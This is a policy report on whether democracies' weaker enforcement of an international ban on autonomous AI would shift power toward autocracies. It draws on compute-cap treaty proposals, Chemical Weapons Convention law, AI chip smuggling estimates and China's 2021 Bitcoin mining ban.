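# Whether uneven enforcement of a ban on autonomous AI would shift power toward autocracies

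## What a ban on autonomous AI would forbid and why uneven enforcement is said to help autocracies

A ban on autonomous AI would forbid artificial intelligence systems that pursue goals on their own, but would still let people use AI as a tool. No country has such a law, but researchers and campaigners have published proposals that come close to it. These tend to work like arms control and environmental treaties, in which governments agree on limits together and each government enforces them at home. One objection is that democracies would police their own companies and citizens loosely while autocracies policed theirs tightly, which would leave the autocracies stronger. Whether that follows depends a good deal on exactly what the ban forbids and who might break it.

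### Autonomous AI and tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues against building AI that surpasses people, describes a spectrum from passive systems, which supply information for the user to act on, to agents, which take actions themselves with little outside input. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to send is near the passive end. A system told to raise a shop's sales, which then spends a week writing code, buying advertisements and contacting customers, is near the agent end. Here, autonomous AI means a system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. Tool AI, which would stay legal, means a system that does bounded tasks under human direction.

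Aguirre worries about the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI). He does not think autonomy is dangerous by itself, and he would leave self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, under the kind of regulation they already have. His definition of tool AI is therefore broad. It includes narrow systems with superhuman skill, general systems that answer questions without acting, and even some autonomous systems, so long as their makers can guarantee limits on what the systems will do. He admits that this boundary is hard to maintain, because it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A firm could train a lawful assistant, and a customer could turn it into an unlawful agent with some extra software.

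### What the proposals would prohibit

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it, so the proposals measure computation instead, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI, is easier to track than software because it comes mostly from specialised, costly chips that few companies make.

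Aguirre would cap both the compute used to train a model and the speed at which it runs. The speed cap is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, a common unit equal to the full capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. When he wrote in March 2025, nobody had trained a system above his training cap. He concedes that caps this high would mainly stop a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and would probably not stop an AGI strong enough to disrupt a society. To address autonomy itself, he relies on liability law, with licensing to follow. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm regardless of fault, while makers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim exemption.

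The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has proposed a stricter scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as a full treaty text with commentary.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
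|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Training reported or supervised above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Running speed forbidden above | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | no cap |
| Control of hardware | security features built into the chips | any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The two ceilings on training differ by a factor of a thousand, so estimates of how much lawbreaking a ban would face depend on which one is used. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware threshold is also low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at full capacity, they would take about a week to reach the training level at which supervision begins and about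 two years to reach the forbidden level. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, reasoning that better algorithms would otherwise let people train equally capable models with fewer chips.

Their draft does not forbid autonomy. A company that ran an existing model as an agent would generally stay within the rules. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already public, and that controls on running AI would have to be more invasive than controls on training it. A full ban on autonomous AI would therefore go further than the MIRI draft. It would have to govern how people use models as well as how firms make them, and many more people use models than make them.

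Both proposals rely on national governments for enforcement. Aguirre wants the jurisdictions that host AI systems to impose the caps, and he remarks that an international prohibition needs no global police force because sovereign nations could enforce the agreed rules, as they do under many treaties. Under Article I of the MIRI draft, each state "prohibits and prevents" the forbidden development within its own borders. Article IV bars each state from carrying out oversized training runs or permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, and Article V gives it 120 days to find and register every large chip cluster on its territory. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the statute that Congress passed in 1998 to bind American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

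The draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve each supervised training run in person and would let states demand inspections of one another, so compliance would not depend entirely on national good faith. But this outside scrutiny is strongest at the big data centres. For stocks of chips below the sixteen-chip line, governments promise only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to notice when someone is assembling a larger cluster, so that is where enforcement could differ most between countries.

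### Who might break the ban

Large AI firms such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek are the most visible potential violators, because they are well known, employ many people and run data centres that show up in satellite images and electricity bills. Small private violators are start-ups, research groups, criminal gangs or individuals working with a few chips, rented computing capacity or a downloaded model. State programmes are AI projects that a government runs or commissions, openly or in secret. A firm that breaks the ban on its government's orders counts as a state programme. Large firms and small groups that act without such backing are both private violators, but a government that can easily shut down a large firm may not know that a small group exists.

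Treaty scholars make a related distinction between involuntary and voluntary defection. Involuntary defection happens when a government wants to comply but cannot get its own legislature, firms or citizens to go along. Voluntary defection is a deliberate breach by a government that could have complied. The objection about uneven enforcement concerns involuntary defection. Its central quantity is the enforcement gap, the difference between democracies and autocracies in the share of banned private activity that continues after the ban. In a hypothetical case where 30 percent of that activity continued in democracies and 10 percent in autocracies, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The gap does not show which side has more banned activity left, because that also depends on the size of each side's industry.

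In this report, a democracy is a state whose voters can remove the government in competitive elections and whose courts can overrule it. An autocracy is a state where neither voters nor courts seriously constrain the rulers. Many countries fall in between. The United States and China are the main cases because they lead in AI and any agreement would need both. The comparison also counts Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as democracies, and Russia and the Gulf monarchies as autocracies. Relative power means a state's military, economic and technological capability compared with a rival's. A ban could leave every country with less AI capability than it would otherwise have had and still raise the relative power of whichever country lost least.

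### The claim and its premises

Set out in steps, the claim is this:

1. Democracies would enforce the ban less fully than autocracies.
2. A larger share of the banned private activity would therefore continue in democracies.
3. That continuing activity would cost democracies power relative to autocracies.

Each step of the argument needs its own support. Lax policing leads to violations only if somebody has the chips, skill and motive to break the law. Violations also do not obviously weaken the country where they occur. In most arms control disputes, the fear is that a country where forbidden work continues will get ahead of one that stopped. Here the country with weaker enforcement is supposed to fall behind, so proponents must explain why illegal autonomous AI would do that country more harm than good, for instance through crime or accidents.

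The closest published arguments date from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, released an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. One opponent of a pause predicted that illegal labs would appear inside the pausing countries and train their models remotely, on hardware in countries that had not paused. Such labs would presumably care less about safety than lawful ones. The least cautious researchers would join foreign employers, some without leaving home, and governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment while they had the chance. Enforcement would also get harder every year as chips became cheaper and smaller.

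That account of leakage is fairly detailed, and it supports the idea that some banned work would survive in countries with a ban. But the same writer assumed from the start that the pause would not be international. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole made a similar assumption in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, which appeared a week after the letter. They argued against advocates of a "unilateral halt" that limiting AI development would create more strategic problems than it solved for democracies facing competitors like China. Their historical example was the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and continued its own programme. In that case a state chose to break the rules itself, which has no bearing on whether Moscow policed private laboratories better than Washington did.

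Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed AI development, authoritarian countries would keep going, since nobody had a meaningful way to make them stop. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours restraint, but it too lists ceding ground to authoritarian regimes among the main ways such efforts could do net harm.

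These arguments concern a one-sided pause, or a treaty that autocratic governments refuse or cheat on. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a one-sided American pause. Uneven enforcement is a different case, because both sides have accepted the ban and the autocracy complies with it better. Critics of a one-sided pause assume that continued AI work makes a country stronger, while the claim about uneven enforcement requires that it make a country weaker. A person could hold both views by saying that AI adds to national power when a government or its favoured firms control it and subtracts from that power when lawbreakers do, but this needs an argument that the 2023 critics had no reason to make.

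Two counterclaims accept that the gap would exist but deny that it would favour autocracies. The first is that the tight control an autocracy needs to enforce the ban would also slow its innovation. The second is that the gap concerns private actors, while the balance of power between states depends on what governments do in their own programmes.

### The political position in late 2026

Within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower AI development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei, who had written that authoritarian countries would never stop, now proposed coordinating with them. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing of models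 before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. None of these would outlaw autonomous AI. President Trump pushed back against the labs' call, and the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety. Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, news broke that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as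 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) covered the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both men saw guardrails as a good thing, at least at a minimal level, but when asked what that level was, he said they had not gone into definitions, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Trump* (2026). The most concrete result was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding covers how governments use AI in their own armed forces and places no obligations on private companies or citizens, so it gives neither country a rule to enforce against them.

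## What limits enforcement in democracies

Even if a democratic government wants to enforce a ban, the legislature can reject the treaty, a judge can refuse a search warrant, companies can lobby, and voters can replace the leaders who signed. The United States has already overcome these obstacles for one comparable treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of poison gas, and it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, much as an AI treaty might let them into private data centres.

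### From signature to law

The United States signed the convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, as Tucker recounts in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the drafters deliberately left at least two years between signing and entry into force so that governments could prepare for inspections and make violations a crime. The rest of the delay was largely political. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and opponents argued, as the Heritage Foundation did in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, that inspectors would not catch a determined government and that the treaty would only deceive law-abiding countries.

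The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention five days before it took effect, but Congress still had to pass a law applying it to private companies. Both houses passed a bill, but it died after the House attached a rider just before a recess and the Senate did not vote on it, as the arms control analyst Amy Smithson wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*. A new version became law in October 1998. In July 1999, six and a half years after the convention was signed, the government was still only proposing its detailed rules on inspections and samples, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999). A similar delay starting with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would last until the middle of 2029.

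Whether states ratify the treaties they sign seems to depend little on how the treaties are written. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues used a database of 128 arms control agreements to study why some states sign and never ratify. Neither the number of verification mechanisms nor the presence of rules on compliance and disputes had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between signing and ratification. They think domestic politics explains the gap, but their data cannot test that, so they rely on earlier research and individual cases, several of them American. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and in 2019 President Trump withdrew the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Senate had never approved. If the Senate rejected an AI treaty, American firms could lawfully continue their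 work on autonomous AI, so the result would be at most a one-sided ban, not an unevenly enforced one.

Parliamentary systems can move faster because the government usually controls the majority that has to approve its laws. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, a year before the convention took effect and more than two years before Congress acted. The British act also lets a minister authorise international inspections, whereas American law requires a judge's approval if the owner objects. Much of the American delay came from the country's constitution rather than from democracy in general.

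Lobbying can strengthen or weaken enforcement. American chemical companies supported the convention and accepted its inspections, while members of Congress pushed to weaken it. AI companies have been less cooperative in Europe, where dozens of firms asked the European Union in 2025 to delay its AI Act and Meta withheld a model from the market. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as some evidence that strict rules drive companies away, since companies, unlike armies, can move to a laxer country. A ban that covered every major country would leave companies with fewer places to go.

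Enforcement also depends on whether the president is willing to carry out the law. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump, who took office that month, told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale, which took about a year. He was able to suspend enforcement even though the law was clear, had support from both parties and concerned national security.

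### Inspections under the 1998 law

The convention allows two main kinds of inspection at private sites. Routine inspections check plants that have declared certain chemicals. Challenge inspections let one member state demand a short-notice search of any site in another. The 1998 act, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, treats the two kinds very differently.

The owner of a site may refuse either a routine or a challenge inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then go to a judge. For a routine inspection it needs only an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. The judge must issue one promptly if officials show, among other things, that the plant is on the list of plants required to report, that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure, and that the visit stays within certain limits. For some classes of plant, one of those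 limits is 20 inspections a year nationwide. For a challenge inspection the government needs a criminal search warrant, so officials must describe the place and things they want to search and show probable cause, meaning concrete grounds to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government whose suspicions came from spies might be unwilling to give such evidence to an American judge.

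Congress added two more exemptions. The president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security interests, and no sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. Smithson pointed out that the first exemption contradicts the obligation to accept challenge inspections at any time and place. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that supporters of the convention also worried that other countries would copy the American provisions and weaken the treaty.

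So far the exemptions have done less damage than these critics feared, mainly because no one has tested them. No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that the inspectorate still prepares for one. The president has had no request to refuse, and no judge has had to decide what counts as probable cause. American law may have discouraged challenges to the United States, but it does not easily explain why no state has demanded to search a site in Russia or Syria. The ban on exporting samples made little difference to ordinary inspections, because inspectors bring their own analytical equipment. It would matter in a serious dispute, when other governments would have to trust a laboratory on American soil.

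The treaty as a whole has done fairly well. It had 193 member states by December 2025, and its members finished destroying all declared stockpiles in 2023, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. The United States and Russia both missed the deadline for destroying their stockpiles (Koplow 2013). This precedent gives little support to the idea that a democracy must comply less well than an autocracy.

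An AI ban would put more strain on the same rules. A large data centre resembles a declared chemical plant because officials know where it is, and a judge would have little reason to refuse a routine warrant. If a group has a dozen undeclared chips in an office, the police would need probable cause, which would be hard to show because a computer running a forbidden program looks and sounds like one running a lawful program. The 1998 act also bars inspectors from "research data" unless the convention requires access. This hinders them little at a chemical plant, but the main evidence of an illegal training run would be its code and logs. A treaty would have to explicitly require access to such records, or rely more on less intrusive methods such as controls built into the chips.

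### Free speech and federal power

In the 1990s the American government classed encryption software as a munition. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that his source code, the human-readable form of the program, was speech protected by the First Amendment. The panel found the licensing scheme to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission to publish. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

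The panel's reasoning protects publishing, which is only a small part of what a ban would forbid. Training a model on ten thousand chips is conduct rather than speech, and Congress can regulate it much as it regulates running a reactor. The provision in current proposals most open to a free-speech challenge is probably the MIRI draft's ban on research into more capable AI, since researchers communicate their results in papers and code. Courts have yet to settle whether model weights count as speech. If they do, the government would struggle to stop people from posting powerful models online, which would help small private violators. It would help large companies much less, because they would still need to run the models.

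A case under the chemical weapons law tested the limits of federal power. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act, whose wording covers almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that her conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not made clear that the act covered such a local crime. The other three would have held that Congress had no power to cover it.

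Careful drafting would solve most of this problem. AI companies sell across state lines, and Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, so a ban on what they do would be easier to defend in court than Bond's prosecution was. The court has even let Congress ban growing marijuana at home for personal use, because of its connection to a national market. But the federal government cannot order state and local police to enforce federal law, which is one reason marijuana shops came to operate openly in many states despite a federal ban. If a state opposed the AI ban, federal agents would have to look for small violators there without much local help.

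### Chip smuggling

The best numbers on illegal AI activity in a democracy come from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware estimated how many chips reached China anyway by the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Method | Median estimate | 90% range |
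|---|---|---|
| Diversion: known cases of chips leaving legal channels, scaled up for undetected ones | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale: number of sellers in China multiplied by their sales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined figure is about a third of China's AI compute and about 3 percent of the world's. The yearly flow roughly tripled, from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

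Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on indictments and news investigations that together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for exaggerated allegations and undetected cases. The adjustment for undetected cases matters most. Drawing on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch assumed in its central case that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but it treated anything from 10 to 80 percent as plausible. For the resale estimate, it put the number of Chinese sellers in 2024 at 38 to 150 and assumed that most handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring because they use partly separate evidence, although some cases appear in both. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a similarly wide range.

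Trade records offer a cruder check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026). The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The shipments that outsiders can confirm individually add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought.

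Prosecutors have brought several large cases. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment alleges that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China in unmarked boxes. They allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool Super Micro's auditors. Before a government inspection, security cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The broker pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which cut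 ties with all three men.

Earlier that month, the authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, as Law360 reported in *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. He faces up to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice described another case, involving chips allegedly bound for China through Thailand, in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

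Illegal trade in AI hardware evidently continues despite long prison sentences and close official attention, but this does not show that a democracy could not stop its own large firms from building autonomous AI. Smugglers sell to customers in China, where reselling the chips is legal, so American police can reach only one end of the trade. Under an international ban, both ends would be illegal. A smuggled chip also strengthens a rival directly, which an illegal laboratory in California would not. The estimates count smuggled chips but do not give the share of banned trade that continued, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

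The big companies mostly followed the rules. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of them before Washington restricted that model too, in April 2025. Nvidia lobbied against the restriction, and the government lifted it three months later. Large firms would probably respond to an AI ban in the same way, obeying its wording, building systems as autonomous as it allowed, and lobbying to loosen it.

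Known smuggling is also concentrated. The Super Micro case and that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips than it had imported. The evidence in the Megaspeed case is weaker because it comes from journalism, not an indictment. If most leakage passes through a few big channels, a government can cut it substantially without searching many homes or small offices. But small sales may be harder to detect, in which case the list makes the trade look more concentrated than it is.

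### Enforcers outside the government's control

Democracies have courts and state governments that can restrain companies even when the national government prefers not to. Trump has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but Florida, which has a Republican attorney general, sued OpenAI in June 2026. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states have asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

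Private citizens can also sue, and they have asked courts for opposite things. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of the leading labs endorsed slower development, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argued that rivals who agree to slow down are breaking antitrust law and giving customers less for their money, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta under California's unfair competition law, asking a California judge to stop them from developing or deploying any new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

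The antitrust suit is a real threat to voluntary restraint. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks between labs, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. But the suit would pose little danger to a ban passed by Congress, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. The subscribers say they do not object to labs asking Congress for regulation. The nonprofits want a judge to use a general business law to impose something close to a ban, and a judge may well think that such a large decision belongs to a legislature. A clear law would greatly change both suits. Congress could also let private parties enforce it, as it did in the Clean Water Act, which lets citizens sue polluters, as well as regulators who fail to do their duty.

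Clear law seems to matter to companies too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment of the voluntary AI commitments that companies made to the White House, which found average compliance of 53 percent. A large listed company has stronger reasons to obey a statute than to keep a promise. Its auditors, lenders and shareholders would suffer from a prosecution, and any of its thousands of employees could report violations. California passed a law in 2025 that protects employees of leading AI developers who report serious risks, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. Congress could attach similar rewards to an AI ban, though they would probably work better against a large company than against a few people with a rack of chips.

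Much of the evidence on smuggling comes from newspapers, whose reporters telephoned dozens of Chinese chip dealers and compared Megaspeed's imports with its inventory. In November 2026, a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). This reporting helps the authorities find violators, but it also makes violations easier to count in countries with a free press. A comparison based on published cases would therefore tend to make democracies look worse at enforcement than they are.

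## How well autocracies enforce bans on their own firms and citizens

An autocratic government faces few of the obstacles that slow enforcement in Washington. Chinese officials can search an office without an independent judge's approval, and no opposition party can hold up a law by attaching a rider to it. But people in China cannot freely publish the government's failures, so a lack of reported failures may only mean that journalists kept quiet. The most useful evidence comes from things a government cannot easily hide, such as gases that drift over neighbouring countries or computers that have to connect to a worldwide network. Far more of this evidence exists for China than for Russia or the Gulf monarchies.

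### How an order from Beijing reaches a factory

China's central ministries write most of the rules but leave everyday enforcement largely to provincial, city and county governments. Local officials want promotion, which they have usually earned through economic growth, investment and prestigious local companies. Many also have informal arrangements with local businesses. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, because the central government depends on local officials who have different goals and know more about what is going on. When officials shut a profitable factory, their area immediately loses jobs and tax revenue. If they let it keep running, their superiors may never hear about it.

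*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, takes little account of this. It would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years. Each country would set up a regulator, independent of politicians, with the power to stop training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. A critic who considered in 2025 how the plan would work in China thought that no Chinese regulator could have that independence. The critic expected a regulator to follow the treaty at first and then give way gradually, perhaps by under-reporting one training run and accepting a rigged test of another model. A laboratory that was a source of provincial pride might get local officials to delay inspections. It might also train several models below the legal limit and, after its own review board had approved the paperwork, merge them into a much stronger one.

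These scenarios are invented, but local officials in China have behaved in similar ways. During the country's 2013 to 2017 plan to reduce air pollution, local governments in the smoggy industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling air monitors and delaying enforcement. In the city of Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors. Beijing automated hundreds of monitoring stations, which made the readings harder to falsify. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues found that the recorded concentration of particles immediately rose by 35 percent, although the air had not become dirtier.

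Enforcement in Hebei and Shandong improved only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. This is typical of campaign-style enforcement, in which the central government orders a short, intense crackdown and enforcement is lax before and after it. During a campaign, officials close factories because their careers depend on it. Once the inspectors leave, economic growth matters most again. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Beijing in November 2014, the authorities shut factories across the region and kept half the city's cars off the roads each day. Residents called the clear sky "APEC blue", but the smog came back after the summit. The critic of *A Narrow Path* thinks that Chinese AI regulators work in much the same way, enforcing selectively as the Party's priorities change.

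The critic's counterexample is civil nuclear power, which China regulates well by most accounts, even though the regulators sit inside Party-led ministries. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit Chinese sites and work with two national bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. The critic concludes that technical competence and outside checks can largely replace regulatory independence. That is probably right, but nuclear power is an easy case. Reactors are few and very large, state-owned companies run them, and an accident would be a disaster for the Party. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China also chooses which sites to offer the agency for inspection. The nuclear record is therefore weak evidence of how well Beijing would find a private group that wanted to stay hidden.

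### The 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

The ban on Bitcoin mining is a better test, because it applied to private companies and individuals and threatened their profits. Bitcoin miners use computers to guess numbers, and whoever first finds a valid one adds the next block of transactions to a public ledger and earns new coins. Like AI developers, miners need special chips and a great deal of electricity, and they range from large companies to individuals with a few machines. The combined guessing speed of all the machines is called the hashrate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

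China had 75.5 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019, the first month on record (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). Its share had already fallen to about 46 percent by April 2021, before the ban (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). Beijing then banned mining, citing financial stability and the need to save energy. In Sichuan, one of the main mining provinces, a notice gave power companies until 20 June to cut off every mine and ordered local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation" to find any that remained (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). One former miner said working groups came to check that he and others had shut down and removed their machines.

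Bitcoin's global hashrate, the total computing power of its miners, fell by 38 percent in June 2021 as China enforced its ban on mining. Miners could not have faked that drop by hiding their locations, because anyone can estimate the total from how quickly the network adds blocks. The ban therefore shut down a huge number of machines within weeks, whereas Congress took more than five years to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

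What happened next is harder to measure. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives each country's share of mining only up to January 2022. Later figures come from two reports titled *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, one by Hashrate Index (2025), a data service run by the mining company Luxor, and one by Philpot (2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | about 46% | 16.8% |
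| August 2021 | about 0% | 35.4% (43 EH/s) |
| January 2022 | 21.1% (about 40 EH/s) | 37.8% (71 EH/s) |
| October 2025 | 14.1% (145 EH/s) | 37.8% (389 EH/s) |
| June 2026 | 12.2% (115 EH/s) | 36.7% (345 EH/s) |

Cambridge estimated the shares from internet addresses. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and divide the winnings. A few pools told Cambridge how much of their hashrate came from each country, based on the addresses that connected to their servers, and the researchers assumed that miners in other pools had the same distribution. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the sample covered only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and pools formerly headquartered in China dominated it. Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a proxy, an intermediate computer in another place. In August 2021 the Cambridge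 map put more than 9 percent of the world's mining in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining.

China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining was about zero in July and August 2021, then 22 percent in September. Proxies probably explain the jump, since nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think that many Chinese miners had never stopped. They hid behind foreign proxies during the crackdown and switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer, because a distant proxy slows the connection and costs a miner money. The recorded zero therefore understated how much mining continued, and anyone who had assessed the ban in August would have thought it far more successful than it was.

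Much of China's Bitcoin mining survived the ban, despite power cuts and a wide search for miners. Seven months after the ban, it was running at roughly 44 to 70 percent of its earlier level. In the months before the ban, the whole network ran at about 150 to 195 EH/s, and China had between 38 percent of that, judging by the June drop, and 46 percent, or 57 to 90 EH/s. In January 2022 it had about 40 EH/s. Some of that may have come from new machines, which would mean less of the original mining survived, but some miners may still have been hiding behind foreign proxies, which would mean more did.

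Much of the rest moved abroad. A North American mining executive told The Information in 2021 that Chinese miners were selling their machines second-hand or shipping them to places like Kazakhstan. The executive's company planned to add 100,000 machines within a year. Between April and August, the American share of world mining more than doubled, Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 percent and Russia's from 7 to 11 percent. These shares rose partly because China's disappeared, but American hashrate itself also grew, from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s the following January. By the end of 2021, the world's total had almost recovered. The American industry had been growing quickly before the ban, so the ban does not explain all of its later growth.

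After China expelled its mining industry, the United States, a democracy, became the industry's largest host. Kazakhstan's share also grew, but power cuts and political unrest soon reduced it. Chinese companies could move to both countries because mining was legal there. An AI ban that covered every major country would leave companies few places to move, though they could still go to a country outside the agreement.

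Mining in China recovered in the years after the ban. In Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, published in November 2025, a miner in Xinjiang said people there mined with electricity that the province couldn't send elsewhere. Someone at a maker of mining machines gave another reason, which was that some local governments short of cash had built too many data centres, leaving spare power and computing capacity. Making and selling the machines had remained legal. Canaan, the world's second-largest manufacturer, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. CryptoQuant, a data company, estimated China's share of world mining at 15 to 20 percent, a little above the Hashrate Index estimate. Although the table shows China's share falling, the whole network grew so much that China's hashrate more than tripled between January 2022 and October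 2025. Part of that increase came from newer machines, which make more guesses with the same electricity.

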